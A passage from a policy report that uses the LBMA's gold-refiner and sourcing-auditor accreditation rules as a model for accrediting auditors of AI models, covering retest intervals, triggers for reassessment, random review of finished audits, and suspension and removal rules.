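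Failures can also rise because the list keeper has changed its requirements. When the LBMA introduced new responsible sourcing requirements, the number of failures to conform that auditors found at refiners rose from 85 to 110, according to the LBMA's *Sustainability and Responsible Sourcing Report 2025* (2025). The LBMA attributes the rise to the new requirements and usually sees one when it revises its guidance. If an AI list keeper makes its test harder and more auditors fail, it shouldn't assume the auditors have got worse. It could run each new test once without consequences before relying on the results.

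### How long an AI auditor's test stays useful

In its January 2026 revision, METR also estimated that the length of task AI can complete had doubled about every 3.6 months since 2024 on the old tasks, and about every 2.9 months on the new ones. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the length doubles ten times in three years, which multiplies it by about 1,000. The table compares that rate with METR's earlier estimate for 2019 to 2025, a doubling time of seven months.

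| Time between tests | Growth if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | About 1,000 times | 35 times |
| 2 years | About 100 times | 11 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |

If an auditor passed a test in late 2026 and took its next one in late 2029, the models it examined might by then complete tasks 1,000 times as long, or 35 times as long at the slower rate. Refiners face no comparable change between rounds of monitoring.

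The factor of 1,000 is only a rough guide. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a 10% error compounds over ten doublings. If the true doubling time were 10% longer than 3.6 months, the three-year factor would be about 550 and the one-year factor about 8. If it were 10% shorter, the factors would be about 2,200 and 13.

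It is also unclear what a factor of 1,000 means in practice. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all similarly difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and argues that the trend exaggerates what AI can do in real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

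These objections weaken the case for any precise interval, but they don't justify the three-year one. An auditor doesn't need to become 1,000 times better when task lengths grow 1,000 times, but it does need tests hard enough to measure the newest models, and METR's experience suggests that such tests soon become too easy. Its January 2026 revision raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Just over three months later, on 8 May, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research and development were getting harder to measure. An accreditor that approved METR's method in February would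 have approved one that could no longer measure the best models by summer, even though METR is one of the most experienced evaluators and was open about the problem.

A yearly test is a reasonable starting point for auditors that assess models' behaviour or dangerous abilities. The set of 20 short exercises proposed earlier would take a team of four about a week, or roughly 2% of its working year. Testing every six months would keep up better with changes in the technology, but it would double that burden and require the list keeper to make new sample models twice a year. All auditors could take the same test at once, as laboratories do in the LBMA's yearly proficiency scheme, so the cost of making the samples would not rise with the number of firms.

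Some audit work changes more slowly. Checking whether a developer's test records match its release dates takes much the same skills from year to year, so a full retest every three years might be enough. The list should show the date of each auditor's last test and the generation of models that test covered. The LBMA already publishes details of each refiner's most recent monitoring, but a reader would learn less from a date alone about an AI auditor than about a refiner.

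### Choosing triggers

Reassessing firms on a fixed date doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem or admitting to one. It also treats all firms alike, which protects the list keeper from accusations of harassing a particular auditor. But a firm can lose its best people the week after a test and work for nearly a year before anyone checks. Triggers for earlier reassessment fill that gap, provided they are specific enough for the firm to know when it must report.

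"A new kind of model" is hard to define. If it meant every new frontier model, auditors would spend almost all their time taking tests. METR added estimates for seven models between early February and early May 2026, and still listed three recent models it had not measured. A single time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks.

A better trigger would be evidence that an auditor's methods no longer work on the newest models. For example, an auditor might have to report when a model passes nearly all of the auditor's hardest tasks, as METR did voluntarily in May. It might also have to report when it can no longer read a model's reasoning, if its method depends on doing so. Rather than suspend the firm, the list keeper could limit its accreditation to the models its tests can still measure until the firm showed that it had replacement tests.

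The departure of a named lead should prompt a review, and so should the loss of, say, a third of a team within six months, since a team can weaken even if its leader stays. A change of method should prompt a review if it affects the auditor's conclusions. Replacing human graders with an AI model would count, but fixing a bug in a scoring program normally wouldn't.

All these triggers depend on the auditor reporting bad news about itself. The LBMA's rule on unreported changes is a useful model, since it puts the refiner's recent production at risk. A list keeper could withdraw recognition from any report an auditor signed after an unreported change and before that change was approved. This would also hurt developers who had paid for the audits in good faith, so the auditor should have to pay another firm to repeat them. Developers and former employees could report changes too. But a slow decline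 may not set off any trigger, so triggers should add to the yearly test rather than replace it.

### Sampling an auditor's ordinary work

The dip sample is clever because it comes from metal the refiner was going to sell anyway. But the refiner knows about the test weeks ahead and chooses the day. The Supervisor must witness the sampling, but the LBMA doesn't require anyone to watch the refiner's assay. A careful refiner could give that assay to its best chemist. This does limited damage in gold because London vault operators see the refiner's everyday bars and can complain about them.

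With an AI auditor, extra effort could change the result greatly. A firm might have 12 analysts, four who each miss 5% of planted flaws and eight who each miss 30%. If the firm chooses a team of four for the test, it will send the four best. But its analysts miss nearly 22% of flaws on average, and most of its clients will get a weaker team than the list keeper saw. If the list keeper picked the four at random, it would get the best team only once in 495 draws on average. Picking analysts individually could break up people who work well together, so choosing at random among teams that have signed reports in the past year may be fairer.

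That would give a fairer choice of people, but they would still know they were being tested. To get a true sample of normal production, the list keeper should use finished audits. Each auditor could submit a list of all its work from the past year, and the list keeper could choose two or three audits without warning. It would then ask for the original notes, test outputs and drafts, along with records of who did the work and for how long. Another auditor could repeat part of the testing. Watching a live audit, which the European Commission calls a shadow audit when its own evaluator watches, is less useful for this purpose because the auditors know they are being watched.

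The list keeper could rarely reassess an auditor from its published report alone. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions and indicated where they depended on redacted material, but an outsider could not check the reasoning from the report. The list keeper would therefore need the same access as the auditor, and developers would have to agree to this before the audit began.

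Full access wouldn't settle every disagreement. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. A second auditor might study all of it and reach a different conclusion even if neither firm did poor work. The list keeper can't apply a tolerance like the 0.15 here, but it can check whether the first auditor considered the other interpretations and whether its stated confidence matched the evidence.

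The LBMA's five sealed spares, which let it return to the same metal when two results disagree, would be worth copying. An AI developer may alter or withdraw a model soon after an audit, so the auditor should preserve the exact version, the prompts, the software settings and the raw outputs. The developer could keep the model on its own premises to reduce the risk of theft. The auditor would record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. A later reviewer could recalculate the hash to confirm that it had the right model.

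The most realistic test would be to slip a model with a planted flaw into a real audit. Auditors would agree in advance that this might happen, without knowing when. But the developer would have to cooperate, and it could easily warn an auditor it liked or give a hard test to one it didn't. It would also take weeks of expensive work on a model that nobody intended to release. A list keeper might do this occasionally with a willing developer, but mainly review finished audits chosen at random. If a firm does much better on announced tests than on those audits, the list keeper should first check who did the work on each.

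## Suspending and removing a listed firm

The LBMA can suspend a refiner that fails a retest, so that its new bars don't count as Good Delivery until it fixes the problem, or remove it by moving it to the Former List. In practice, most of the refiners known to have lost their place in recent years did so because of sanctions or missing reports on where their metal came from. Whoever keeps a list of AI auditors would also have to decide what to do about reports a removed firm had already signed, and whether it could do without any of its listed firms while auditors were scarce.

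### Grounds and timetable

The LBMA's rules allow suspension or removal for a "persistent or serious breach". Examples include falling below the technical standards, staying below the minimums for output or net worth, insolvency, and responding badly to justified customer complaints. A refiner can also lose its place over a criminal or civil penalty that the LBMA believes could harm its own reputation. Breaching economic sanctions leads to immediate removal. The rules are unclear about who decides. One passage gives the Executive Committee the final decision on a refiner's status, and another gives it to a "Sub-Board Group" that the rules never define.

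An invented gold refiner, Eastmoor, illustrates the timetable. It fails two consecutive rounds of monitoring, and the LBMA suspends it on 1 March 2027. Eastmoor retrains its assayers, passes a new test and returns to the list in August. On 1 June 2029 the LBMA suspends it again because its new owners cannot show that they are respectable. A suspension can last up to 12 months, so if the matter is unresolved after 1 June 2030, Eastmoor moves to the Former List.

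The firm then has three years to apply to return through a simplified process. It must pass a sourcing audit covering the whole time it was suspended or off the list, satisfy the LBMA's background checks and complete Proactive Monitoring. If it applies after 1 June 2033, it must go through the full application again.

Suppose Eastmoor returns in January 2031 but commits another serious breach in October. The LBMA has already suspended Eastmoor twice within five years, so it cannot do so again and moves the refiner straight to the Former List. The simplified route is for refiners that were suspended for 12 months before moving to that list, so Eastmoor would presumably need a full application.

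The rules are harsher on a refiner removed for a compliance failure, which cannot reapply for at least five years. Compliance covers responsible sourcing, sanctions, management controls, the industry's code of conduct and cooperation with the LBMA's inquiries. If Eastmoor had lost its place on 1 June 2030 for skipping its sourcing audits, it would have had to wait until June 2035, two years after the simplified route closed. The rules are unclear about which provision applies when a suspension over sourcing runs past 12 months. They also provide no independent appeal, only a written complaint to the LBMA's own compliance officer. The LBMA plans to review the rules again in 2027, which could settle some of these points (LBMA, 2026).

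### What happens to bars already made

Bars that a refiner made before its removal normally remain Good Delivery. This protects people who bought them in good faith, and it is fairly safe because a laboratory can retest a doubtful bar. The exception is when a refiner is removed for sourcing breaches or sanctions, since a new assay cannot show where gold came from and melting the bar does not change its origin. But read literally, the exception could cover every bar the refiner ever made, including those cast years before the breach, which is more than this reasoning requires.

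Bars made during a suspension don't count as Good Delivery while it lasts, but the LBMA can accept them afterwards. According to the LBMA's *Review Process Case Studies*, Hindustan Zinc, an Indian silver refiner, was off the list for 11 weeks in 2022 because of its sourcing reports. After the firm submitted them, the LBMA reinstated it and accepted all the silver it had refined in the meantime. The 2026 rules forbid the LBMA from accepting such bars if the suspension resulted from sanctions.

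The date stamp on a bar shows only the month and year, which can make the cut-off hard to apply. For example, the LBMA suspended Shandong Gold Smelting from 5 August 2026, so a bar stamped 0826 could have been made before or after the suspension. A vault would have to check the bar's serial number against the refiner's production records.

Removal can also affect bars outside London, because some exchanges rely on the LBMA's lists. The LBMA moved Elemetal, an American refiner, to the Former List on 31 March 2017. Macdonald (2017), in *…and COMEX suspends registration of Elemetal (ELEM) gold and silver brands*, reported that COMEX stopped registering the company's bars the same day, although the LBMA had made no announcement.

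### The Incident Review Process

A retest will not catch a refiner that assays accurately but buys smuggled gold. The LBMA investigates such suspicions through its 11-step Incident Review Process. Staff log the complaint, check the media and the market, and study the refiner's latest sourcing audit. They then question the auditor and carry out a legal review before contacting the refiner at step six. The case next goes to the Physical Committee, lawyers or both, followed by any sanction and public disclosure. The last two steps are to draw lessons and communicate the result. The LBMA may repeat earlier steps if new information emerges, and it may keep a review confidential until the matter is resolved.

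The LBMA can suspend a refiner for a reason other than the suspicion that prompted its review. In June 2021 it opened a review of Kyrgyzaltyn, a state-owned refiner in Kyrgyzstan, over "issues concerning delivery and the potential for fraud". Kyrgyzaltyn was then in a dispute with Centerra Gold, a Canadian company whose Kumtor mine the Kyrgyz government had seized in May, as *LBMA suspends Kyrgyz gold refinery over responsible sourcing failures* reported. In September the LBMA suspended the refiner for failing to submit its annual sourcing audits. Kyrgyzaltyn and the other parties settled the dispute over the gold shipment by legal means, and nobody proved fraud. After the refiner submitted its audits and completed a plan of improvements, the LBMA reinstated it on 3 May 2022 and accepted the bars it had made in the meantime. The LBMA's *Kyrgyzaltyn JSC Reinstated to Good Delivery List* (2022)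 gives the missing audits as the reason for the review and does not mention the shipment.

The LBMA's largest suspension was of six Russian refiners on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It suspended them because of British, European and American sanctions, not because of anything the individual refiners had done. All six were listed for gold and five for silver. The LBMA's *Good Delivery List Update* (2022) said that their existing bars would remain Good Delivery. None of the six appears to have returned to the list. Under the 2026 timetable, a suspension this long means a move to the Former List, and the exception for sanctions could then cast doubt on whether their older bars still count as Good Delivery, despite the 2022 assurance.

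Four recent reviews had no published outcome by early December 2026, and three of the refiners under review have stayed on the list throughout. The LBMA's *Istanbul Gold Refinery (IGR)* (2025) announced a review in October 2025 after reports of an investigation by Turkish authorities. The LBMA's *Heraeus Precious Metals GmbH & Co. KG* (2026) announced another in February because of suspected fraud in the company's recycling business in Hanau, Germany. In June, the LBMA's *Valcambi SA* (2026) gave only "current media reports" as the reason for reviewing the Swiss refiner.

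The fourth refiner, Shandong Gold Smelting, lost its status at once. The United States had added it to a list of companies whose goods it presumes to involve forced labour by Uyghurs and other minorities in China. The LBMA's *Shandong Gold Smelting Co. Ltd* (2026) describes the suspension as an interim measure and notes that the company "firmly rejects" its inclusion on the American list. If the matter is unresolved after 5 August 2027, the refiner will move to the Former List. The 12-month limit applies only to suspensions. The rules set no deadline for reviews, and the Istanbul review has already lasted longer than 12 months. A review of the Indonesian refiner PT Aneka Tambang, over its former managers' conduct in stamping its brand on bars, took more than 17 months. The LBMA's *PT Aneka Tambang (Persero) Tbk (Logam Mulia)* (2025) reports that the review found no "zero-tolerance" breach,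 the most serious kind.

The LBMA's test for removing refiners over sourcing was whether failures "cannot be remediated" or attempts to remedy them had been "significantly poor". RAID (2021), a British human rights group writing jointly with other campaigners, called this test vague and noted that the LBMA's own guidance requires refiners to comply with every section.

The outcomes lend the criticism some support. The LBMA's case studies and later notices describe 12 reviews that it opened between 2019 and August 2026. Seven have closed with the refiner still on the list, four are open, and one led to continuing monitoring of a mine in Tanzania. None has yet ended in removal. Two of the 12 were of the Perth Mint, in 2020 over gold from Papua New Guinea and in 2023 over the doping scandal. Both ended with plans to improve the mint's management systems, and two years later the LBMA made it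 a Referee. The mint may have improved, but outsiders can't easily tell from the short published summaries.

### Why refiners lose their place

According to the LBMA's *2020 Annual Review* (2020), the Former List now gives the reason each refiner was moved there. The LBMA also took off that list changes of name and bar markings, which had been mixed in with real departures. Its public notices and annual reports, along with press reports, document at least 14 suspensions and removals since 2017.

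| Reason given or reported | Number | Refiners |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions or a government's forced labour list | 8 | Ekaterinburg (2018), six Russian refiners (2022), Shandong Gold Smelting (2026) |
| Failure to meet sourcing audit requirements | 2 | Kyrgyzaltyn (2021), Hindustan Zinc (2022) |
| End of production | 1 | A silver refiner, in the LBMA's 2023 report |
| Closure or unspecified "issues" | 2 | Two refiners, in the LBMA's 2020 review |
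| No reason announced | 1 | Elemetal (2017) |
| Failed assay | 0 | None |

The LBMA gave "ownership related issues" as its reason in the Ekaterinburg case. Engineering News' *LBMA suspends Russian precious metals refinery from 'good delivery' lists* reported that the United States had imposed sanctions on the plant's controlling group a few weeks earlier. The LBMA's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) records the silver refiner as the only one moved to the Former List that year.

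Ten of the 14 departures therefore followed legal, political or sourcing events, and none is known to have followed a failed assay. Some may have, since three departures have no clear explanation and a refiner that cannot pass may choose to close or ask to leave. Most listed refiners probably assay well enough, because they have passed a demanding entrance test and get several chances to correct a bad result. They are more likely to lose their listing over a legal, political or sourcing event, which an assay would not detect.

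### Grounds for removing an AI auditor

The list keeper should immediately remove an AI auditor for misconduct such as inventing evidence, concealing a financial tie to a client, or secretly changing a conclusion at a client's request. The list keeper can check only a few reports, so it has to be able to trust the auditor about the rest. It should normally start by suspending a firm that fails two yearly tests in a row or repeatedly draws conclusions its evidence doesn't support, because better staff or methods might solve the problem. It should also suspend a firm that refuses to hand over audit files, and remove the firm if it keeps refusing.

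Missing a flaw should not be enough on its own to get a firm suspended or removed. An auditor that finds 95% of serious flaws is very good, but it still misses one in 20. If one miss could end a firm's accreditation, auditors would avoid the most dangerous models or fill their reports with so many caveats that nobody could use them. The list keeper should instead ask whether a competent auditor with the same access and time would have found the flaw. If the first auditor has preserved the model and its test records, a second auditor can try to find it.

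Copying the LBMA's power to remove a firm over damage to reputation would be risky, because others could damage an auditor's reputation in response to its findings. A developer could sue over a critical report, or a government could impose sanctions on a foreign auditor that had embarrassed a national company. The list keeper might have to comply with the sanctions, but it should publish the reason for the removal so that readers don't mistake the removal for a verdict on the auditor's work.

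The LBMA's 12-month limit on suspensions is also too long for AI auditors. A suspended refiner can still sell gold to customers who don't need Good Delivery bars, but an auditor may have little other work. The hypothetical nonprofit described earlier has a reserve equal to a year's fees, so it could survive a year without fees if its donors stayed and it had no other losses. A firm that depended entirely on fees and had six months' costs in reserve would run out of money halfway through a 12-month suspension. The list keeper should therefore aim to decide within three months. In the meantime, it should let the firm finish current audits under another auditor's supervision, unless the firm is suspected of dishonesty.

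A five-year ban is reasonable for dishonesty, but it should apply to the people responsible as well as the firm. A banned refinery cannot easily start again under another name because it needs a plant, but a team of auditors could resign and open a new company within days.

### Who would notice a bad audit

At least nine of the LBMA's 12 reviews began with something outside its own checks, such as a news report, a criminal investigation or a commercial dispute. An AI list keeper could expect much less help from outsiders, because a flaw that an auditor missed may never cause visible harm, or the developer may quietly fix it or retire the model first. Even after a serious incident, investigators may be unable to trace the harm to a particular model.

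Suppose an auditor completes ten audits a year and misses a serious flaw in one of them. If a fifth of such flaws later become public, a miss would come to light about once every five years. Suppose the list keeper also has another firm repeat two of the ten audits each year, chosen at random. If that firm finds 70% of the missed flaws in the audits it repeats, it would reveal a miss about once every seven years. Together, public disclosures and repeat audits would reveal a miss roughly every three years, which is far too slow to tell a weak auditor from an unlucky one.

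Poor working practices are much easier to find. If the same auditor fails to keep proper evidence in five of its ten audits, a random check of two has a 78% chance of including at least one of them. The grounds for suspension should therefore be mainly faults that show up in the files, such as skipped tests and unsupported conclusions. But a firm with immaculate records can still be bad at finding flaws, and the main protection against that is the yearly tests on models with planted flaws.

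Developers are often the first to learn of a missed flaw, because they see how their models behave in use. Their contracts with auditors could require them to tell the list keeper about any serious flaw they find within a year of an audit, even if they have already fixed it. Some would be reluctant, because the report would embarrass them too. The next firm to audit the same developer should therefore look for flaws that its predecessor could have caught. The list keeper would also need a confidential way for auditors' employees to report misconduct, like the one the LBMA offers to anyone with concerns about a refiner's sourcing.

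### Reports by a removed auditor

Repeating an AI audit is much slower and more expensive than assaying an old bar again, and the model may have changed since the first audit. The list keeper therefore needs a rule for how to treat an auditor's earlier reports once it leaves the list, and the best rule depends on why it left.

| Reason for removal | Status of earlier reports |
|---|---|
| Closure, insolvency, or sanctions unrelated to its audits | They stand until they would normally expire |
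| Failed tests or careless work | Those signed since the last passed test become provisional, and another auditor checks them |
| A concealed tie to one client, or changes made secretly at its request | All reports on that client lapse and need repeating; another auditor checks a sample of the rest |
| Invented evidence | All reports lapse, and any on models still in use need repeating |

The LBMA's approach to old bars is also sensible for audit reports when a firm leaves the list for reasons unrelated to its work. An auditor's bankruptcy, for example, does not make its past reports wrong. But somebody must still watch for changes that would make those reports out of date, so the developer should appoint a new auditor to do this.

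When the problem is competence, the last test the firm passed is a natural cut-off, though an imperfect one, because the firm may have started to decline soon after it. The new auditor could check a report without repeating the whole audit, by rereading the evidence and rerunning the most important tests, and then confirm the report, correct it or ask for a full repeat. The LBMA's *Umicore SA Business Unit Precious Metals Refining (Umicore)* (2026) records a precedent in gold, where a second firm repeated a sourcing audit of Umicore, a Belgian refiner, after the first audit was doubted.

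Dishonesty calls for a harsher rule because the files themselves may be false. Cancelling every report over a tie to one client would still be excessive, since the auditor had no such reason to favour the others. Cancelling them all is easier to justify when a firm has invented evidence, because it may have done so in any of its audits.

If a removed auditor has eight current reports, six at AAL-1 and two at AAL-2, repeating all the audits would cost at least $3.8 million to $5.6 million at the prices Brundage and colleagues guess. The reserve suggested earlier includes enough to repeat only the firm's largest audit, and the rest of the money may disappear as its clients leave. The list keeper should therefore first repeat the audits of the most capable and widely used models, and let reports on retired models lapse without a replacement.

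Developers that acted in good faith would need time to find another auditor. If a report became invalid overnight, a hospital or government department might have to stop using a system that was sound. A grace period of 90 days would avoid this, as long as the developer told its customers immediately that the audit was in doubt. The list keeper should be able to shorten the period if the report concerned a severe danger. A developer that had helped to deceive the auditor should get no grace period.

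### Removing a firm when there are few others

The threat of removal may not be credible if other firms can't take over the work. Suppose five firms audit frontier developers, and the largest does 40% of the audits. If the list keeper removed it, the other four would have to do two-thirds more work to replace it. Developers might miss legal deadlines through no fault of their own, and governments would press the list keeper to relent. The largest firm could reasonably expect to stay listed after almost any scandal. The LBMA has far more freedom to remove refiners. Even the six Russian refiners were equivalent to only about 9% of the 70 gold refiners it had counted in 2020.

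The list keeper could more credibly threaten smaller penalties. It could publish a warning, forbid the firm to take new clients, or make it pay another auditor to repeat part of each audit. It could also restrict the firm to certain subjects or to AAL-1 work. Suppose the largest firm is careless about biological risks, which make up a quarter of its audits. If it lost only that speciality, the other four firms would have to take over 10% of the field's work, and their workload would grow by a sixth. That would be difficult if few of them employed biologists, but much easier than replacing the whole firm.

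The LBMA's sourcing programme already relies mostly on steps short of removal. Auditors grade each failure to conform, and a refiner must correct a high-risk one within a month. Of the 110 failures recorded for 2024, the LBMA classed 36 as medium risk and 14 as high risk, compared with six high-risk failures the year before. It treats a failure to conform as failing the programme only if the breach is zero-tolerance. A list keeper can use such steps to correct many problems that would never justify removal.

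A list keeper can also use mild penalties to avoid imposing a severe one, which is close to what RAID feared. The LBMA's ban on a third suspension within five years is a useful safeguard. For AI auditors, a third restriction within three years could lead automatically to removal. But a list keeper afraid of losing a large firm might hesitate to impose the second restriction. Publishing the findings of every review, even those that end without a penalty, would make such hesitation easier to spot.

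The list keeper has to be able to remove a dishonest firm, whatever its size. Restricting the firm's scope would not be enough, since a firm that invents evidence about cyberattacks cannot be trusted on biological weapons either. The list keeper could prepare for a removal by asking each developer to name a reserve auditor and by arranging for government AI institutes to take on urgent audits. Honest specialists from the removed firm could move to its competitors, which would preserve much of the field's auditing capacity. If a backlog remained, regulators could let developers keep existing models in use for a limited time but make them wait for an audit before releasing more capable ones.

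## How the LBMA accredits auditors of responsible sourcing

Since 2012 the LBMA has had a separate programme to check how refiners choose their suppliers, because purity tests cannot show whether gold came from a mine run by an armed group. Refiners must choose the auditor for their yearly audit from a list of firms that the LBMA calls Approved Assurance Providers. The LBMA removes auditors from this list, as it removes refiners from the Good Delivery list.

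### What the auditor checks

Each year a refiner writes a public report on how it vetted its suppliers, and a confidential annex on the quantities of metal it received and the countries the metal came from. Under the LBMA's *Responsible Sourcing Programme Third Party Assurance Guidance*, the auditor judges whether these documents fairly describe what the refiner did, and whether its managers correctly assessed how well it met the programme's objectives. The auditor's conclusion on the public report is published, but the detailed findings normally go only to the refiner and the LBMA.

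Refiners rate their suppliers by risk. A small mine in a conflict zone requires a thorough investigation, including a visit, while a low-risk supplier may need little more than a check on who owns it. The refiner's scrutiny depends largely on this rating, so an auditor's most important job is to challenge ratings that seem too low. Auditors interview managers, read the refiner's files on a sample of suppliers, and compare deliveries with transport and assay records.

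The LBMA accepts only audits done under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts. Assurance is an independent conclusion meant to give readers more confidence in what a company reports. The standard has two levels, reasonable and limited. Reasonable assurance requires more evidence, and the auditor states whether the company's report meets the criteria. In Umicore's *Independent Assurance Report* for 2025, for example, Arche Advisors concluded that the Belgian refiner's report was "prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with the Criteria". In limited assurance, the auditor states only whether it found any sign that the report falls short. Forvis Mazars' *Independent Limited Assurance Report on Refiner’s Responsible Sourcing Compliance Report*, on the Swiss refiner MKS PAMP for the same year, concludes that "nothing has come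 to our attention" to suggest that the refiner prepared its report unfairly.

The two firms also did different work. Arche evaluated Umicore's whole process for identifying risks and sampled both new and existing suppliers. Forvis Mazars asked MKS PAMP's managers what had changed since the previous year, traced those changes, and made sure its sample covered new suppliers and new types of material. An audit that concentrates on changes could easily miss an old problem that the previous audit missed.

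The LBMA's *Responsible Gold Guidance V9* requires a new auditor to start with reasonable assurance. If the auditor finds nothing worse than low-risk failures, the refiner may choose limited assurance for the next two years, after which reasonable assurance is required again. For example, a refiner that changed auditor for 2026 could have limited assurance for 2027 and 2028, but a medium-risk failure in 2027 would mean reasonable assurance for 2028.

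### Getting on the list

The LBMA's *Approved Assurance Provider Terms & Conditions* (December 2025) define an applicant as a firm together with the employees or contractors it nominates. The firm submits evidence of its competence and internal controls, and each nominee submits a CV and a form on skills and experience. Anyone who joins later must complete the same form before working on an audit. The firm pays a non-refundable fee of £500, and the LBMA's Compliance Panel, which consists mostly of senior managers, reviews the application. The LBMA aims to reply within eight weeks of receiving everything it needs, and has sole discretion over whom to admit.

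Approved firms pay an annual fee and must carry "adequate" professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims over faulty work. The terms set no minimum amount of insurance, and no minimum age or net worth for the firm. Similar terms would admit many of the young AI evaluators that the LBMA's thresholds for refiners would exclude. But without such thresholds, the LBMA depends more on its own checks of competence.

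One of those checks is an exam, which auditors take after compulsory training and before their first audit. The LBMA's *Sustainability and Responsible Sourcing Report 2024* (2024) gives the pass mark as 80%, up from 70%, and the LBMA has removed auditors who scored lower. An exam can show that auditors know the rules, but not that they will press a confident refinery manager for evidence. A written exam for AI auditors would have the same weakness, and would be a poor replacement for testing them on models with planted flaws.

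The LBMA also limits what each auditor may do. Its *Responsible Sourcing Report 2020* (2020) describes two restrictions that the LBMA introduced with the 2020 list. The first determines whether a firm may work worldwide, in one region or in one country. The second determines which kinds of refiner it may audit, and some firms may audit only refiners that buy all their metal in their own country. A firm can have a restriction lifted by showing that it has dealt with the reason for it.

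An auditor must be financially independent of the refiner. It also must not have helped design or set up the refiner's supply-chain controls in the previous 24 months, because it might then be auditing its own work. After ten years the refiner must change auditor, or at least the partner in charge if the LBMA accepts its reasons for keeping the firm. The ten years started on 1 January 2022, even for existing relationships, so no refiner has to change auditor before the end of 2031.

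### Supervision before and after the audit

Supervision starts a month before the audit, when the auditor sends the LBMA a form with the audit's dates, staff, plan and proposed sample size, along with any bad news about the refiner. The LBMA (2024) described this form in a letter to campaigners. LBMA staff may then call the auditor to pass on what they have heard from the media, campaigners or the market. In 2024 they held such discussions with the auditors of every high-risk refiner. In March 2024 the process also led the LBMA to restrict where one audit firm could work, because of concerns about how the firm allocated its resources.

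LBMA staff attend some audits in person, including those of five refiners in 2024. That year there were about 100 refiners and 27 approved auditors. At five audits a year, staff would need about 20 years to see every refiner's audit and more than five years to see every auditor at work, even if they never saw the same refiner or auditor twice.

After each audit, LBMA staff review the reports, and the Compliance Panel signs off those on higher-risk refiners. The LBMA can also inspect an auditor's records at any time. If it doubts an audit, it can get a second opinion in two ways. If all parties agree to a peer review, an independent assessor examines whether the auditor's procedures and conclusions were reasonable. In a Special Assessment, the LBMA selects a different auditor to investigate a specific issue at the refiner, which may turn up facts that the first auditor never saw.

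### Removals

The LBMA removed five audit firms in 2019. It had lost confidence in how one of them assessed risk, and the other four no longer met its criteria, in some cases because they could not switch to ISAE 3000. It also removed a lead auditor for poor performance without removing the auditor's firm, which is useful when there are few firms to choose from.

The LBMA removed 11 more auditors between the start of 2023 and April 2024, and three firms in 2025. It removed Arkan and Ergin, a Turkish firm, on 13 February and Bureau Veritas China on 21 October, saying only that they no longer met its requirements. PwC Belgium left the list on 13 June because of unresolved questions about its work for Umicore.

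A removed firm must wait at least a year before it reapplies, compared with five years for a refiner removed over a compliance failure. If the one-year rule covers removals before December 2025, all three firms could have reapplied by late October 2026. A year seems short for a firm that has acted dishonestly, though the LBMA could still reject its application.

The LBMA appears to find it much easier to remove auditors than refiners. One likely reason is that some auditors were removed after failing exams or not meeting criteria, which leaves little to argue about. The keeper of a list of AI auditors could also make removal easier by setting requirements that a firm clearly either meets or doesn't.

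A refiner can also lose its place on the list because of an auditor's conclusions. On 8 May 2026 the LBMA suspended two Chinese silver refiners after SLR Consulting declined to give their sourcing reports a clean conclusion (LBMA, *Guangxi Nandan Nanfang Metal Company Limited*, 2026). This brought the number of documented suspensions and removals of refiners since 2017 to at least 16. The two suspensions are also evidence that some auditors will report findings that are very damaging to a refiner.

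### The Umicore case

In early 2025 the LBMA noticed a critical press article about a mine that supplied Umicore. LBMA staff who reviewed the audit of Umicore's sourcing for 2024 also doubted whether the auditor had challenged the company's risk ratings enough. The LBMA opened an Incident Review on 7 April 2025 and removed PwC Belgium from its list two months later. PwC had audited Umicore's sourcing for 2023. It had also audited the company's sourcing for 2019 under a sister scheme, according to PwC's *Independent Limited Assurance Report on the LPPM Refiner’s Compliance Report*. The LBMA's notices on the case record no finding that PwC broke its rules.

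Arche Advisors then repeated the 2024 audit. In its *Independent Assurance Report*, dated 18 September 2025, Arche gave Umicore a clean conclusion with reasonable assurance but drew attention to seven failures. Umicore graded one as high-risk and six as medium-risk in its accompanying report.

The high-risk failure was that Umicore's screening tools had missed bad publicity about several mines that supplied it. Umicore had also relied on certificates held by some mines, although Arche found risks there in its own searches. In several cases Umicore had not kept the evidence of its checks, and some of the web links it had saved no longer worked. Arche doubted that Umicore had enough staff and tools for the job. Umicore attributed the screening failure to not knowing what recent AI tools could do, and required its staff to use Copilot, an AI assistant, to look for risks and bad publicity.

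Arche could reach a clean conclusion despite the seven failures because it was judging whether Umicore's report was fair. Umicore acknowledged in the report that it complied only partially with the guidance on management systems and on identifying risks, so Arche was in effect confirming that Umicore had described its own weaknesses accurately.

Arche also audited Umicore for 2025 and found two medium-risk failures. Umicore had no documented plan for visiting potentially high-risk suppliers, and no agreed definition of the "spot business" it exempted from compulsory visits. On 30 March 2026 the LBMA closed the review, noting that Arche had found no zero-tolerance breach in either year. Umicore had stayed on the Good Delivery List throughout. The closing notice does not mention the high-risk and medium-risk failures, so a buyer who read only the notice might think the repeat audit had found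 nothing important.

To the LBMA's credit, its own staff questioned the audit. But the review lasted almost a year, and it is unclear how independent the repeat audit was. The LBMA's notice does not specify who chose Arche, and Arche's report names Umicore as the client that hired it.

### What campaigners objected to

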